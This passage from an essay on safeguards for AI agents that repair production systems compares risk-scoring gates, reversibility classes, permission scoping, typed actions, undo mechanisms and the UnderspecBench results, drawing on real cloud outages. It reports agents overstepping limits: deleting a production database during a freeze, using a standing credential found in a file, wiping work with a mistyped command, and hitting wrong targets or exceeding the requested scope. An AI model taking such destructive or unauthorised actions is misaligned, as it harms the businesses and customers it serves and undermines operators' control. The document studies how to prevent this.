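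More seriously, with a threshold of 0.6, the formula can never block a configuration rollback, however large the blast radius. *B* cannot exceed *Bmax*, so *B* / *Bmax* is at most 1 and *RC* cannot fall below *r*, which is 0.90 for a configuration rollback.

Suppose the model proposes a different configuration rollback, one that would degrade all five services for the whole simulated period. Its *B* is the sum of the weights, 2.10, which is the worst possible result for the shop, yet it scores 0.90 and runs. It also raises *Bmax* to 2.10, which changes the ledger restart's score to 1 − (0.595 / 2.10) × 0.90 = 0.745. Adding a very damaging option therefore makes the other options appear safer. The restart, which previously needed a person, may now run without one, although its predicted damage is the same.

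The simulation affects the decision only when the model proposes several repairs to compare. With only one repair, *B* equals *Bmax*, so *RC* equals *r* whatever the simulation found. Even a restart of an unused test service would score 0.10 and wait for a person.

Both problems come from measuring damage relative to the other candidates. An agent would avoid them by dividing each action's damage by a fixed amount, such as the worst damage the shop is prepared to accept, and refusing any action above that amount. GuardedAct already has what it needs to do this. It labels each action low, medium or high risk by comparing its *B* with those of 50 past incidents, but the published decision rule doesn't use the label.

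### How reversible is an action?

Rolling back a configuration can itself cause an outage, so it is a mistake to give every rollback a score of 0.90, as if returning to an earlier state were nearly always safe. This happened at Microsoft on 2 February 2026. Because of faulty data, an automated job had disabled anonymous access to the wrong storage accounts, which virtual machines needed to start up. Engineers tested the reversal in one region and then restored access region by region. All the blocked work resumed at once, and the surge overwhelmed an identity service that many other products use. Engineers added capacity twice without success, and eventually had to remove all traffic from the service and let it back gradually. The load from the repair caused about six hours of failures for customers in two US regions.

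Restoring access was still the right decision, but the rollback had its own blast radius. GuardedAct's stubs would probably not have revealed it either, because they replay the last few minutes of measurements, which would not have contained the requests waiting to restart.

A rollback can also appear complete when it isn't. During an outage on 24 April 2026, Microsoft began returning a networking component to its previous version. One zone recovered to more than 99% availability in about an hour. Six hours later it became unstable again, because the rollback had not reached every group of machines. In some places, the rollback required rebuilding full copies of the data on new machines, which slowed it further.

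Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five reversibility classes in place of a single number, running from R0, for actions that only read, to R4, which includes anything disclosed to outsiders and any call the system doesn't recognise. To put an action in R1, the class for exact restoration, an operator must establish three things:

- the earlier state exists in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action;
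- whoever acted can write that state back without needing another person;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

At the shop, a configuration change to payments might meet all three conditions. Deleting rows from the ledger might meet the first if there is a backup, but fail the second because only a database administrator can restore the ledger.

An action can also become harder to undo as time passes. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then had someone else change another part of it. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original perfectly but erased the other person's work. Similarly, if an agent corrupted the ledger at 14:10 and restored a 14:00 snapshot an hour later, it would delete all the real payments recorded since 14:00. Undoing the corruption would be much harder at 15:10 than at 14:11, so a score fixed by the type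 of action can't be right at both times.

People may also disagree about which class an action belongs to. The pair drafted labels for a list of tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and gave 148 of them a class. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Sufi mostly approved an AI's suggestions, so the mismatch doesn't measure how much people disagree, but it is a reason to distrust a reversibility score given to two decimal places.

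When undoing an action takes several steps, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step. If an agent can restore a configuration (0.95) and redirect traffic (0.90) but can't recover deleted rows (0), the sequence scores 0. An average would be 0.62, which is misleading because the rows are still gone.

Kang and colleagues tested this as a gate in simulated customer service, blocking any action that scored below 0.80. Average task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of business. Four of six models did better on airline bookings, but five of six did worse on retail. A gate based on reversibility alone blocks irreversible actions even when the customer wants them. At the shop, such a gate would stop payments from taking money if refunds were difficult.

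### GuardedAct's results

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network running on 30 Kubernetes pods. They caused each of five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and an invalid rate limit, 100 times. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Typed actions, no simulation | GuardedAct |
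|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |

The runbook's results partly support the complaint about fixed rules. It applied the same repair to every fault of a given type, and harmed nearly a fifth of the healthy services. But more than half of the improvement over direct execution came from replacing free-form commands with typed actions, before damage estimates were added.

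The remaining drop, from 14.2% to 5.2%, combines the effects of two changes. GuardedAct estimated the damage of each action, and it also sent 35% of actions to people, while the other three methods sent none. Sending a random 35% of actions to people who never made a mistake would cut collateral damage from 14.2% to about 9.2%. On that assumption, human review alone could account for roughly five of the nine points, and the damage estimate for the other four. To separate the two effects, Cai and colleagues would have needed to run the typed actions with the same share sent to people, but chosen without the damage estimate.

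The reported timing also doesn't seem to account for human review. Simulation added 8.2 seconds per action, and 52.6 + 8.2 is 60.8 seconds, which leaves only 0.6 seconds of GuardedAct's average recovery time for human review of a third of its actions. An on-call engineer needs longer than that to open the alert. The paper doesn't describe who reviewed the escalated actions or how their time counted toward recovery.

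The tests that removed one part of GuardedAct at a time could have helped, but Cai and colleagues report only their effect on recovery, not on collateral damage. Removing the confidence gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, which they attribute to risky actions causing new failures. But when they kept the gate and lowered its threshold from 0.9 to 0.3, recovery rose from 65% to 94%. Removing the gate should be much like setting the threshold to zero, so recovery should have stayed high. Cai and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

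### Separate limits for separate risks

GuardedAct's formula lets a good reversibility score make up for enormous damage. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, avoid this by never adding the risks together. Their system gives each proposed repair three scores:

- spread, or how much of the system the action is likely to disturb;
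- irreversibility, which is 1 minus the predicted chance of a successful rollback;
- uncertainty, or how much five separately trained models disagree about the outcome.

Each score has its own limit, which varies with the situation, and exceeding any limit rules the action out. A configuration rollback that would take down the whole shop would exceed the limit for spread, even if it were easy to reverse.

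The spread score comes from the dependency graph. Write the graph as a matrix *A*, with a row for each service and a positive entry wherever that service calls another, scaled so that each row adds up to 1. The entry of *A*² for checkout and the ledger then gives the weight of two-step paths from checkout to the ledger, and *A*³ does the same for three steps. For a target *t*, the score is

b = average over all services v of σ(α₀[v = t] + α₁A(v, t) + α₂A²(v, t) + α₃A³(v, t)).

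The bracket is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The system learns the weights α from a record of past actions and which services showed trouble within 60 seconds. With the shop's arrows, restarting the ledger reaches payments and reports through α₁, checkout through α₂ and the gateway through α₃. The formula uses paths that end at the target, so it covers the target's callers, which is where errors and delays spread.

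The average weights all services equally, so breaking a given number of them adds less to the score at a company with more services. At Uber, which has about 6,000, breaking four as critical as those on the shop's purchase path would add less than a thousandth. An operator there would need to set a very low limit or give critical services more weight.

After the limits rule out some candidate actions, the system ranks the rest by expected success. It then carries out the best one, asks a person, or waits for more evidence. This policy, learned from logs, is designed to resolve as many incidents as possible while keeping the average rate of false repairs (actions that fail or make things worse) below 10%.

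In one test, the payment service had lost part of its network connection. The runbook called for a restart, which risked corrupting transactions in progress and affecting six other services. The restart scored 0.52 for spread, 0.59 for irreversibility and 0.38 for uncertainty. The system rejected it because its irreversibility score was slightly above the limit of 0.55. Instead, the system drained the service's connections, an action that scored 0.21, 0.12 and 0.31 on the same measures, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

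Dai and colleagues ran their experiments on Train Ticket, a sample booking application with 41 services, and injected 11 kinds of fault.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Without the risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
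| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Fixed threshold for escalation | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |

Escalation also makes this table harder to interpret. An incident that a person resolves counts as resolved, and removing the risk limits cut escalations from 36.5% to 3.8%. Part of the rise in false repairs may therefore come from escalating fewer incidents to people.

It is also unclear from the paper whether the false-repair rate is a percentage of all decisions or only of the actions the system carried out. The 10% budget applies to the average over all decisions, including those the system passed to a person. If the measured rate does too, the 11.2 false repairs in every 100 decisions came from at most 63.5 actions, a failure rate of about 17.6% per action, which is hardly better than the runbook's 18.3%. If the rate covers only actions the system carried out, the improvement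 is real.

Dai and colleagues also compared five methods after adjusting each to send about 34% of decisions to people, which removes most of this problem. The full method had a false repair rate of 11.4%. The other four, including two that controlled a single overall risk, had rates between 13.8% and 14.8%. This is the best evidence in either study that estimating several kinds of damage improves decisions beyond the benefit of asking people. The full method's rate was about a sixth lower than the next best, a much smaller difference than the 39% reduction the paper reports against the runbook. The comparison leaves out the runbook, the ungated language model and the version with one combined score. Including that last version would have shown most directly whether separate limits help.

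The budget is not a guarantee. The system's false repair rate was 11.2% with a budget of 10%, and 7.8% with a budget of 5%. However, the system tolerated wrong diagnoses fairly well. When the researchers replaced the true cause with a random one in 30% of incidents, false repairs rose to 15.1%, still below the runbook's rate with correct diagnoses.

The logs that trained the system would be difficult to collect at a real company. A simulated operator generated them and chose a quarter of its actions at random, each in an isolated copy of the application that the researchers reset afterwards. A shop can't learn how bad a ledger restart is by trying it at random during sales. Its records will mostly cover repairs that experienced people thought were safe, so they will contain little information about the dangerous ones.

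### When the estimate is wrong

In both studies, researchers injected one fault at a time into sample applications. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that real incidents overlap, begin with noisy alerts and often come from code or configuration changes. They built a test with about 60 overlapping faults per run, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. They didn't test GuardedAct's formula or Dai and colleagues' limits, but overlapping faults would make both harder to use. If the reports service is already failing when an agent restarts the ledger, the simulator's baseline includes that failure, and it may not register any further harm.

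A more faithful copy would help with some errors. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a copy built from snapshots of the affected components, which runs candidate repairs on real software instead of stubs. Such a copy could show that the ledger takes six minutes to start. It would still need realistic traffic to show what happens when thousands of waiting customers return together. In February, the reversal worked when Microsoft's engineers tried it in a real test region.

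Averages from past actions can also mislead, because the same action can do more damage under some conditions than others. Dai and colleagues illustrate their scores with two repairs that are equally likely to succeed. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing a cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. The cache scores are reasonable for an ordinary cache under normal conditions, but in Sweden in September, clearing caches at peak time started the outage that lasted almost six hours.

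A tool that estimates blast radius can itself cause an outage. On 23 July 2026, Microsoft began repairing one optical device in its network on the US west coast. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), a post on a blog about system failures, discusses the company's review. A bug in the program that calculates the blast radius of a repair expanded the job from one device to every optical device carrying traffic out of a data centre. A safety check was supposed to confirm that one of two redundant paths would stay open, but it examined each device separately, found that the network could do without any one of them, and approved the job. Taking all the devices out of service disconnected the data centre and affected customers for about five hours.

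The designers of the check had not expected a request covering a whole data centre. GuardedAct also scores its candidates one at a time. If one agent proposed restarting the main copy of the ledger and another proposed restarting the standby, each restart could get a low score on the assumption that the other copy was running. To catch this, the gate would have to add up the effects of every action in progress, including actions taken by people.

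Microsoft also had an automatic system for undoing such changes. It detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but it needed the network connection that the repair had cut. A reversibility score based on past repairs of single devices would have been high.

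## The case for limiting what the agent can do, whatever it knows

If Microsoft's repair tool could have taken only one optical device out of service at a time, the bug in its blast-radius program would probably not have caused an outage in July. A cap like that doesn't use an estimate, so it still works when an estimate is wrong. People who favour limits assume that context will sometimes be missing or wrong, and that any model, rule check or damage estimate that relies on it will then give wrong results. They therefore look for the worst thing an agent could do with the access it has, and change the system until the organisation could survive it.

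Government security advice also supports limiting what agents can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on Australia's official cyber security site, tells organisations to plan for agents to behave unexpectedly. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it prioritises resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

### One mistyped command

The approach is older than AI agents. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer was investigating a slowdown in the billing system for S3, the company's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly. The command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported the index of every object stored in the region. Without the index, S3 couldn't read,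 write, list or delete objects there.

The index and a second subsystem needed a full restart, which AWS hadn't done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown so much that restarting took longer than expected, and normal service returned after 4 hours and 17 minutes. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update its public status page, because the page's administration tool depended on S3.

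The engineer had permission and had chosen the right command, so more context probably would not have prevented the typing error. AWS instead changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. AWS also brought forward work to divide the index into smaller partitions, called cells, which reduce the blast radius and recover faster. The capacity check still depends on a correct minimum for each subsystem, but that figure changes far less often than the facts of an incident.

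### Permissions, credentials and backups

Least privilege is the principle that each person or program should have only the access its job requires. Few organisations achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had too much access. The misconfigured role in the Kiro incident and the account-wide token at PocketOS also granted more access than the job required.

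Companies usually grant access by role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because an agent's task arrives as text and a program can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. The agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable or evasive it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity.

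At the shop, the agent investigating slow payments would have its own identity, separate from any engineer's login. For an hour it could read monitoring data and change the payments service, but it would have no credential for the ledger database. It couldn't restart or delete the ledger even if nobody had told it about the freeze.

The shop would also have to remove standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks. Otherwise, the agent might find one in a file, as the PocketOS agent did. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that Google grants its agents access only on demand. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and stores none on disk.

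It can be hard to decide what access a task needs. "Fix slow payments" could reasonably include the ledger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing work into tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for broader access than anyone intended. It also recommends limiting both which tools an agent can use and what values it can give them. An agent that is allowed to change the number of copies of the payments service shouldn't be able to set it to zero.

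Backups limit the damage from overly broad permissions, but only if the agent can't delete them as well. After the PocketOS incident, a Railway employee wrote in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that the company was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion couldn't remove both. The employee still advised keeping an off-site copy of anything important.

The shop could send the ledger's backups to a separate cloud account in which no agent can delete anything. The standby copy can't replace these backups, because it repeats every change to the main copy, including deletions. With hourly backups, the shop could still lose up to an hour of sales records, so it would also need to save a continuous log of transactions.

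### Caps and staged changes

The shop could apply Amazon's capacity check to the ledger by requiring that one healthy copy always be available to serve payments. An agent could then restart the standby, but it couldn't restart the main copy until the standby was ready to take over. The rule would also stop two agents from restarting both copies at once, provided the check and the restart happen as one step. Otherwise both agents could pass the check before either restart began.

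Google does something similar when an agent tries to drain a cell. A control program checks that enough capacity remains elsewhere and enforces a global rate limit.

In a staged rollout, an agent changes a few copies of a service and checks the results before continuing. Suppose the payments service has ten copies with equal traffic, and the agent introduces a setting that makes every purchase fail on any copy that has it. If the agent changes one copy and notices the problem after ten minutes, the shop has lost a tenth of its purchases for ten minutes, equivalent to one minute of complete outage. If it had changed all ten at once, every purchase would have failed for those ten minutes.

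Nobody can restart a single database in stages. Staging also does little to prevent harm that appears only when many parts change together, as happened in Microsoft's region-by-region recovery in February.

### Seven permitted actions

Permissions determine which services an agent can change, and a fixed list of typed actions determines what it can do to them. Typed actions help because one missing flag can reverse the meaning of a free-form command. In *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, Bell describes an agent that tried to remove one file from a project's history with `git filter-repo`, which keeps only the named file unless a flag tells it to remove that file instead. The agent left out the flag and wiped out several days of work. A typed action called "remove file from history" would have had only one meaning.

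The strongest published result for typed actions comes from *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, April 2026), which gave agents seven such actions: restart a service, drain its traffic, restore its traffic, cut off an unstable dependency, limit the rate of requests, change the number of copies, and roll back a configuration. The agents ran on GPT-4 and sent each plan to a small program, which was the only component that could change the system. The program used recent traces to check that the plan's targets belonged to the group of services involved in the fault, and it checked that no other repair conflicted. It then ran the plan. If a step failed, it reversed the completed steps that had a reversal.

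Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if, excluding the first five seconds after it, response times or error rates rose more than 10% above their levels in the minute before the agent first acted and stayed that high for more than 30 seconds. The live tests used sample applications with injected faults.

| Agent's tools | Harmful in simulation | Harmful in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted commands | 77 of 100 | 27 of 30 |
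| Typed actions | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed actions, with a second model reviewing plans | 4 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

In another live test, agents with typed actions handled 100 incidents, 20 for each of five kinds of fault, and caused no harm by this definition. The true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3.6%. No unrestricted agent faced these 100 incidents, so the 90% baseline comes from the separate run of 30 in the table. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model with unrestricted commands might do much less damage.

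The definition of harm also favours restarts. The minute before an agent acts usually includes some of the fault, and restarting a service that is already down can hardly make it 10% worse. A complete outage of half a minute wouldn't count as harm either. The ledger restart would count, because payments was slow but still working, and the restart stops it for six minutes.

Bindschaedler's system would probably have allowed that restart. Payments depends on the ledger, so the ledger is in the permitted group. Agents have to drain a service before restarting it only if more than 20 other services call it, and the ledger has two direct callers. Only the model's review might have stopped the restart. In the simulation, which assumed the worst about how damage spreads, typed actions alone still caused harm in 24% of incidents, and adding the review cut that to 4%. Limiting an agent's actions doesn't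 seem to remove the need for judgement about context.

The list left out destructive database changes and anything else with unclear or permanent effects. Actions that take payments or send messages to users needed emergency approval from an operator. The list also left out switching to a standby database, clearing a cache and changing DNS records, though an organisation can add an action if it specifies how to reverse or compensate for it. In the shop's case, the agent could restart the ledger but couldn't make the two most promising repairs, moving traffic to the standby or stopping the heavy query directly.

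The restriction did not make repairs faster. The models needed about 13 seconds to diagnose, plan and review. Services that Kubernetes would have restarted by itself in about 10 seconds took 23.

### Undo in STRATUS

Undo allows an agent more freedom, because the system can reverse a bad repair afterwards. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a set of agents around the rule that a repair must not leave the system worse than before. They measure how bad things are with a severity score,

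severity = w₁ × (alerts) + w₂ × (broken service commitments) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines),

where the weights are positive and a total crash counts as infinite. Each repair then goes through four steps:

1. The system records its current state and severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent can change anything.
3. The system measures severity again.
4. If severity has not risen, the repair stays. If it has, an undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try something else.

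Severity provably never ends above its starting value, because a repair that is kept cannot raise the score and undoing a failed repair returns the system to exactly its previous state. The proof assumes that undo is perfect and that nobody else is making changes.

STRATUS undoes a repair using a stack, a list that it reads from the newest entry to the oldest. Each entry holds a command and the earlier state of whatever the command changed. STRATUS is meant to refuse any action that has no matching undo, or replace it with one that does. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume. It also blocks commands that combine several steps, because nobody could check every possible combination.

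The guarantee covers the system's state between repairs, but customers also experience what happens during them. In one of the paper's examples, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before undo returns it to 15. At the shop, a ledger restart that ended with fewer alerts would satisfy the rule and stay in place, even though no one could buy anything for six minutes.

Kang and colleagues raise the separate problem that a person can inspect STRATUS's undo steps only after the actions have run. A plan for reversing an action would be more useful to an approver before the action runs.

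Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next best agent. In ITBench it solved 9 of 18, or 50%, compared with a reported 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. In AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved only 3 of the 13 problems when it could retry without undoing failed repairs, and 2 when it had a single attempt.

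STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems in ITBench both with and without undo. The faults in eight of those problems disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs, which the researchers acknowledge may not work on real systems. Success in AIOpsLab also fell to between 33% and 56% when they increased the randomness of the model's output. Undo probably helps an agent explore repairs, but the evidence comes from one small benchmark and an old model. A stronger model might get more repairs right the first time and need undo less.

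These figures all count solved problems. Chen and colleagues didn't report how often repairs made a system worse with and without undo, which would have tested the rule more directly. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) grades STRATUS's benchmark results as weaker evidence than reports on agents in production, but adds that each production report comes from the company that built the agent.

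### Deleted data and sent messages

Many actions cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, 203 of which do more than read. Their draft labels put 115 of those 203 in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class for exact restoration. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory and state, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment, were even rarer.

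An undo feature can also cover less than its users expect. Some time after Railway recovered PocketOS's data, another customer lost the tables of a production database to a `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` command and asked for the same kind of recovery (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The reply was that Railway could restore a deleted volume, but this command had run inside the database and left the volume intact. Railway couldn't reverse it without a backup that the customer had set up, so the customer had to try rebuilding the data from the database's own logs.

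One reply is to delay permanent actions. Railway now does this for deleted volumes, and the shop could hold an agent's emails to customers for ten minutes so that a person could cancel them. If an action can be neither delayed nor reversed, the agent shouldn't have it. This approach works well for deletion but less well for a restart, because sales lost during those six minutes can't be recovered even if the database comes back perfectly.

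### Harm through a shared dependency

A small, routine, permitted action can also do great damage if it affects something that many services share. This happened at AWS in October 2025, without an AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that automated programs maintain the DNS records that tell other systems where to find DynamoDB, a database service. One program checked that its set of addresses was newer than the one in use, but it ran so slowly that the check was out of date by the time it wrote, and it replaced a newer set with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set as part of its normal clean-up, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

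Customers couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours. Other services that relied on it had problems until the following afternoon, about 14 and a half hours after the outage began. A rule that the list of addresses may never be empty would have stopped the deletion, much as the minimum-capacity check would have stopped the S3 command. AWS promised protections against incorrect DNS records. It also planned to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, because false failures had taken working machines out of service during the outage.

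An agent at the shop could cause similar trouble with access to the reports service alone. Suppose it scales the service from 2 copies to 20, each copy opens 20 connections to the ledger, and the ledger accepts 300 in total. The 20 copies try to open 400, and payments can no longer connect. The agent caused this with a permitted, easily reversible action on a low-ranked service. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a related problem, in which permissions that look harmless individually combine into a risk.

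The reply is to put the limit on the shared dependency. If the ledger accepts at most 50 connections from the reports service, the extra copies slow that service or cause errors in it, but payments keeps working. The limit also protects the shop from careless people and faulty programs. When the agent acts, it no longer needs to know that reports uses the ledger, but an engineer had to know this to set the limit.

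### Repairs that need more power

Limits can prevent a necessary repair. AWS's automation couldn't restore DynamoDB's DNS records, so engineers had to do it by hand. The system that manages AWS's servers then became stuck in a backlog, and engineers had no established procedure for recovering it. They got it moving by limiting new work and restarting selected machines. An agent with Bindschaedler's seven actions might have managed that last step, but it couldn't have changed the DNS records.

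People who favour limits can answer that an agent should get extra access only for the emergency, or should leave unusual repairs to a person. Google's autonomy levels mostly follow this pattern. Temporary access is safer than permanent access, but it still relies on someone reading the request carefully, and Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt.

For the ledger, whether to block the agent from restarting the database depends on how often a restart is the right repair. Suppose the database has locked up completely and an engineer needs 15 minutes to respond. Blocking the restart would keep the shop closed for those 15 minutes, while a needless restart on another day would close it for six. The limit therefore reduces the total time the shop is closed if it prevents more than 2.5 needless restarts for each necessary one it delays. Deleting the ledger is different, because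 almost no urgent repair requires it and the loss could be permanent.

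## Do agents act more carefully when told what is at stake?

Whether the shop should block restarts of the ledger database depends on how often an agent would restart it needlessly. People who favour context injection expect fewer needless restarts once the agent knows that a sale is on and that the payments service writes to the ledger. But warnings don't always work. The Replit agent deleted a production database after its user had repeatedly told it about a freeze. To measure how much warnings help, researchers have to give agents the same task with and without a warning and compare what they do.

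The closest published experiment on operations work is UnderspecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026. Agents made far fewer mistakes when the request specified exactly what to change, but they were hardly more cautious when it indicated that the action would affect a production or shared system.

### How UnderspecBench works

UnderspecBench has 69 operations tasks, such as restarting a deployment, rolling back a release, deleting old branches of a code repository and silencing a known alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Each has one correct action, and the request for that action comes in 32 versions that differ in three ways:

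- Clarity of intent has four levels, from a fully specified action to loose wording that leaves the agent to judge what the user wants.
- Certainty of target also has four levels, from a complete and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels. The wording places the operation either on a contained surface or on a shared or production one.

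Each of the 69 tasks has 32 versions (4 × 4 × 2), for a total of 2,208 prompts. The researchers wrote the clearest version of each request by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases. All 32 versions of a task use the same files, services and tools, so any difference in behaviour must come from the wording or from chance.

The agents ran in isolated containers, with real copies of light tools such as git and imitations of heavy ones such as the Kubernetes command line. They could run any command without asking for permission. After each run, a program compared the state of the system before and after. It recorded whether the agent had performed the intended action, changed a wrong target, or exceeded the necessary scope, for example by deleting more than the user asked for. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else.

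Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open harness that works with many models. They also ran Haiku in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex.

### A name helps more than a warning

The table gives the averages for the extremes of each scale. The last column is the product of the other two and shows how often a request led to damage in the wrong place.

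| Wording of the request | Runs in which the agent acted | Of those, runs that hit a wrong target | Wrong target, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9% | 9.6% | about 7% |
| Target vague | 59.5% | 75.1% | about 45% |
| Intent clear | 72.3% | 31.9% | about 23% |
| Intent vague | 58.5% | 50.4% | about 29% |
| Low blast radius | 65.5% | 37.3% | about 24% |
| High blast radius | 64.0% | 37.6% | about 24% |

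Naming the target cut wrong-target damage from about 45% of runs to about 7%. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes rose from 8.6% to 67.9%. Describing a larger blast radius changed almost nothing. Agents acted slightly less often, and outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. When agents did act, 43.0% of high-stakes runs were safe successes, compared with 42.4% of low-stakes runs.

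These averages give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, which had more runs and acted in 83% of them whatever the stakes. If all five combinations count equally, agents acted in 58.0% of low-stakes runs and 55.9% of high-stakes runs. Haiku acted about three percentage points less often when the stakes were high, in both harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini acted five points less often in OpenCode and 1.4 points more often in Codex. High stakes may therefore make models that sometimes hesitate less likely to act, but the effect is too small to protect a production database.

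The paper's abstract states that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, by hitting a wrong target or exceeding the scope. According to the introduction and detailed results, those percentages count only runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate across all runs because it rarely refrained from acting, though its actions were no worse than most other models'.

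The experiment suggests distinguishing identifying facts, which establish the right command or the object it should act on, from severity signals, which indicate how much harm a mistake would do. The summary that the shop's agent received before restarting the ledger contained both. "PRODUCTION" and the long-running query from reports are identifying facts, as is the critical path that led ARBITER to the right service. "All purchases fail" and the count of 9,000 calls an hour are severity signals. They make a restart look worse but don't point to a better repair.

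Ji and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. When several branches could be "the old one", the agent has an obvious question to ask, and agents did ask more questions as the target became vaguer. A warning about production raises no such question because it leaves no particular fact missing. In what appear to be the figures for Claude Code, the agent asked a question in 42.0% of low-stakes runs and 47.1% of high-stakes runs. Ji and colleagues call this flat, though the increase is another small sign of caution.

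How often a model asks questions also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of its runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. Haiku asked often in both harnesses, and DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs.

### What the flat result leaves open

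An agent can be careful and still act as often in high-stakes runs as in low-stakes ones, because the intended action was correct in every version. If a user clearly asks for the restart of a precisely named production service, a careful agent should restart it. Caution would make more sense when the stakes are high and the target is vague. If agents had held back in those cases, their remaining high-stakes actions would have been more accurate than their low-stakes ones, but the wrong-target rates were nearly identical, at 37.6% and 37.3%.

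A more serious problem is that the researchers added cues suggesting a production system as they made the intent vaguer, so the intent scale also contained severity signals. Agents acted less often along this scale, with the rate falling from 72.3% of runs to 58.5%. In Claude Code, it fell from 57.8% to 34.2% between the second and third levels. Some of that caution may be a response to the production cues, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the vague wording. It may therefore understate how much severity signals matter.

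The blast-radius cue also appeared only in the wording of the request. An agent that inspected the container would have found the same files and services in both versions, with no catalogue entry or list of callers to confirm the danger. A verified record might influence a model more than a phrase does. The comparison between the scales is also uneven, because blast radius had two levels and target certainty had four.

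The experiment covered fully autonomous agents, mostly running small models, so the rates don't predict how often a supervised agent would cause an incident. Larger models may do better, but some evidence suggests that size alone doesn't help much. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, report that every model tested in SABER took harmful actions at a rate above 54%, and that the rate changed little between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. They also found no clear effect of size in their own smaller comparison.

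For the ledger, the results by type of system may matter more than the averages. Agents exceeded the necessary scope at rates of 14.4% to 37.6% on tasks such as editing a project's dependencies or deleting a build file, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. The infrastructure figure is rough because the paper lists seven tasks in that group in one place and three in another. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared mechanisms, such as routing rules and quotas, where an edit meant for one service affects others. Naming the right service doesn't prevent that damage, because the agent would also need to know what else uses the mechanism. UnderspecBench didn't vary that information.

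### Tests in which the stakes changed the decision

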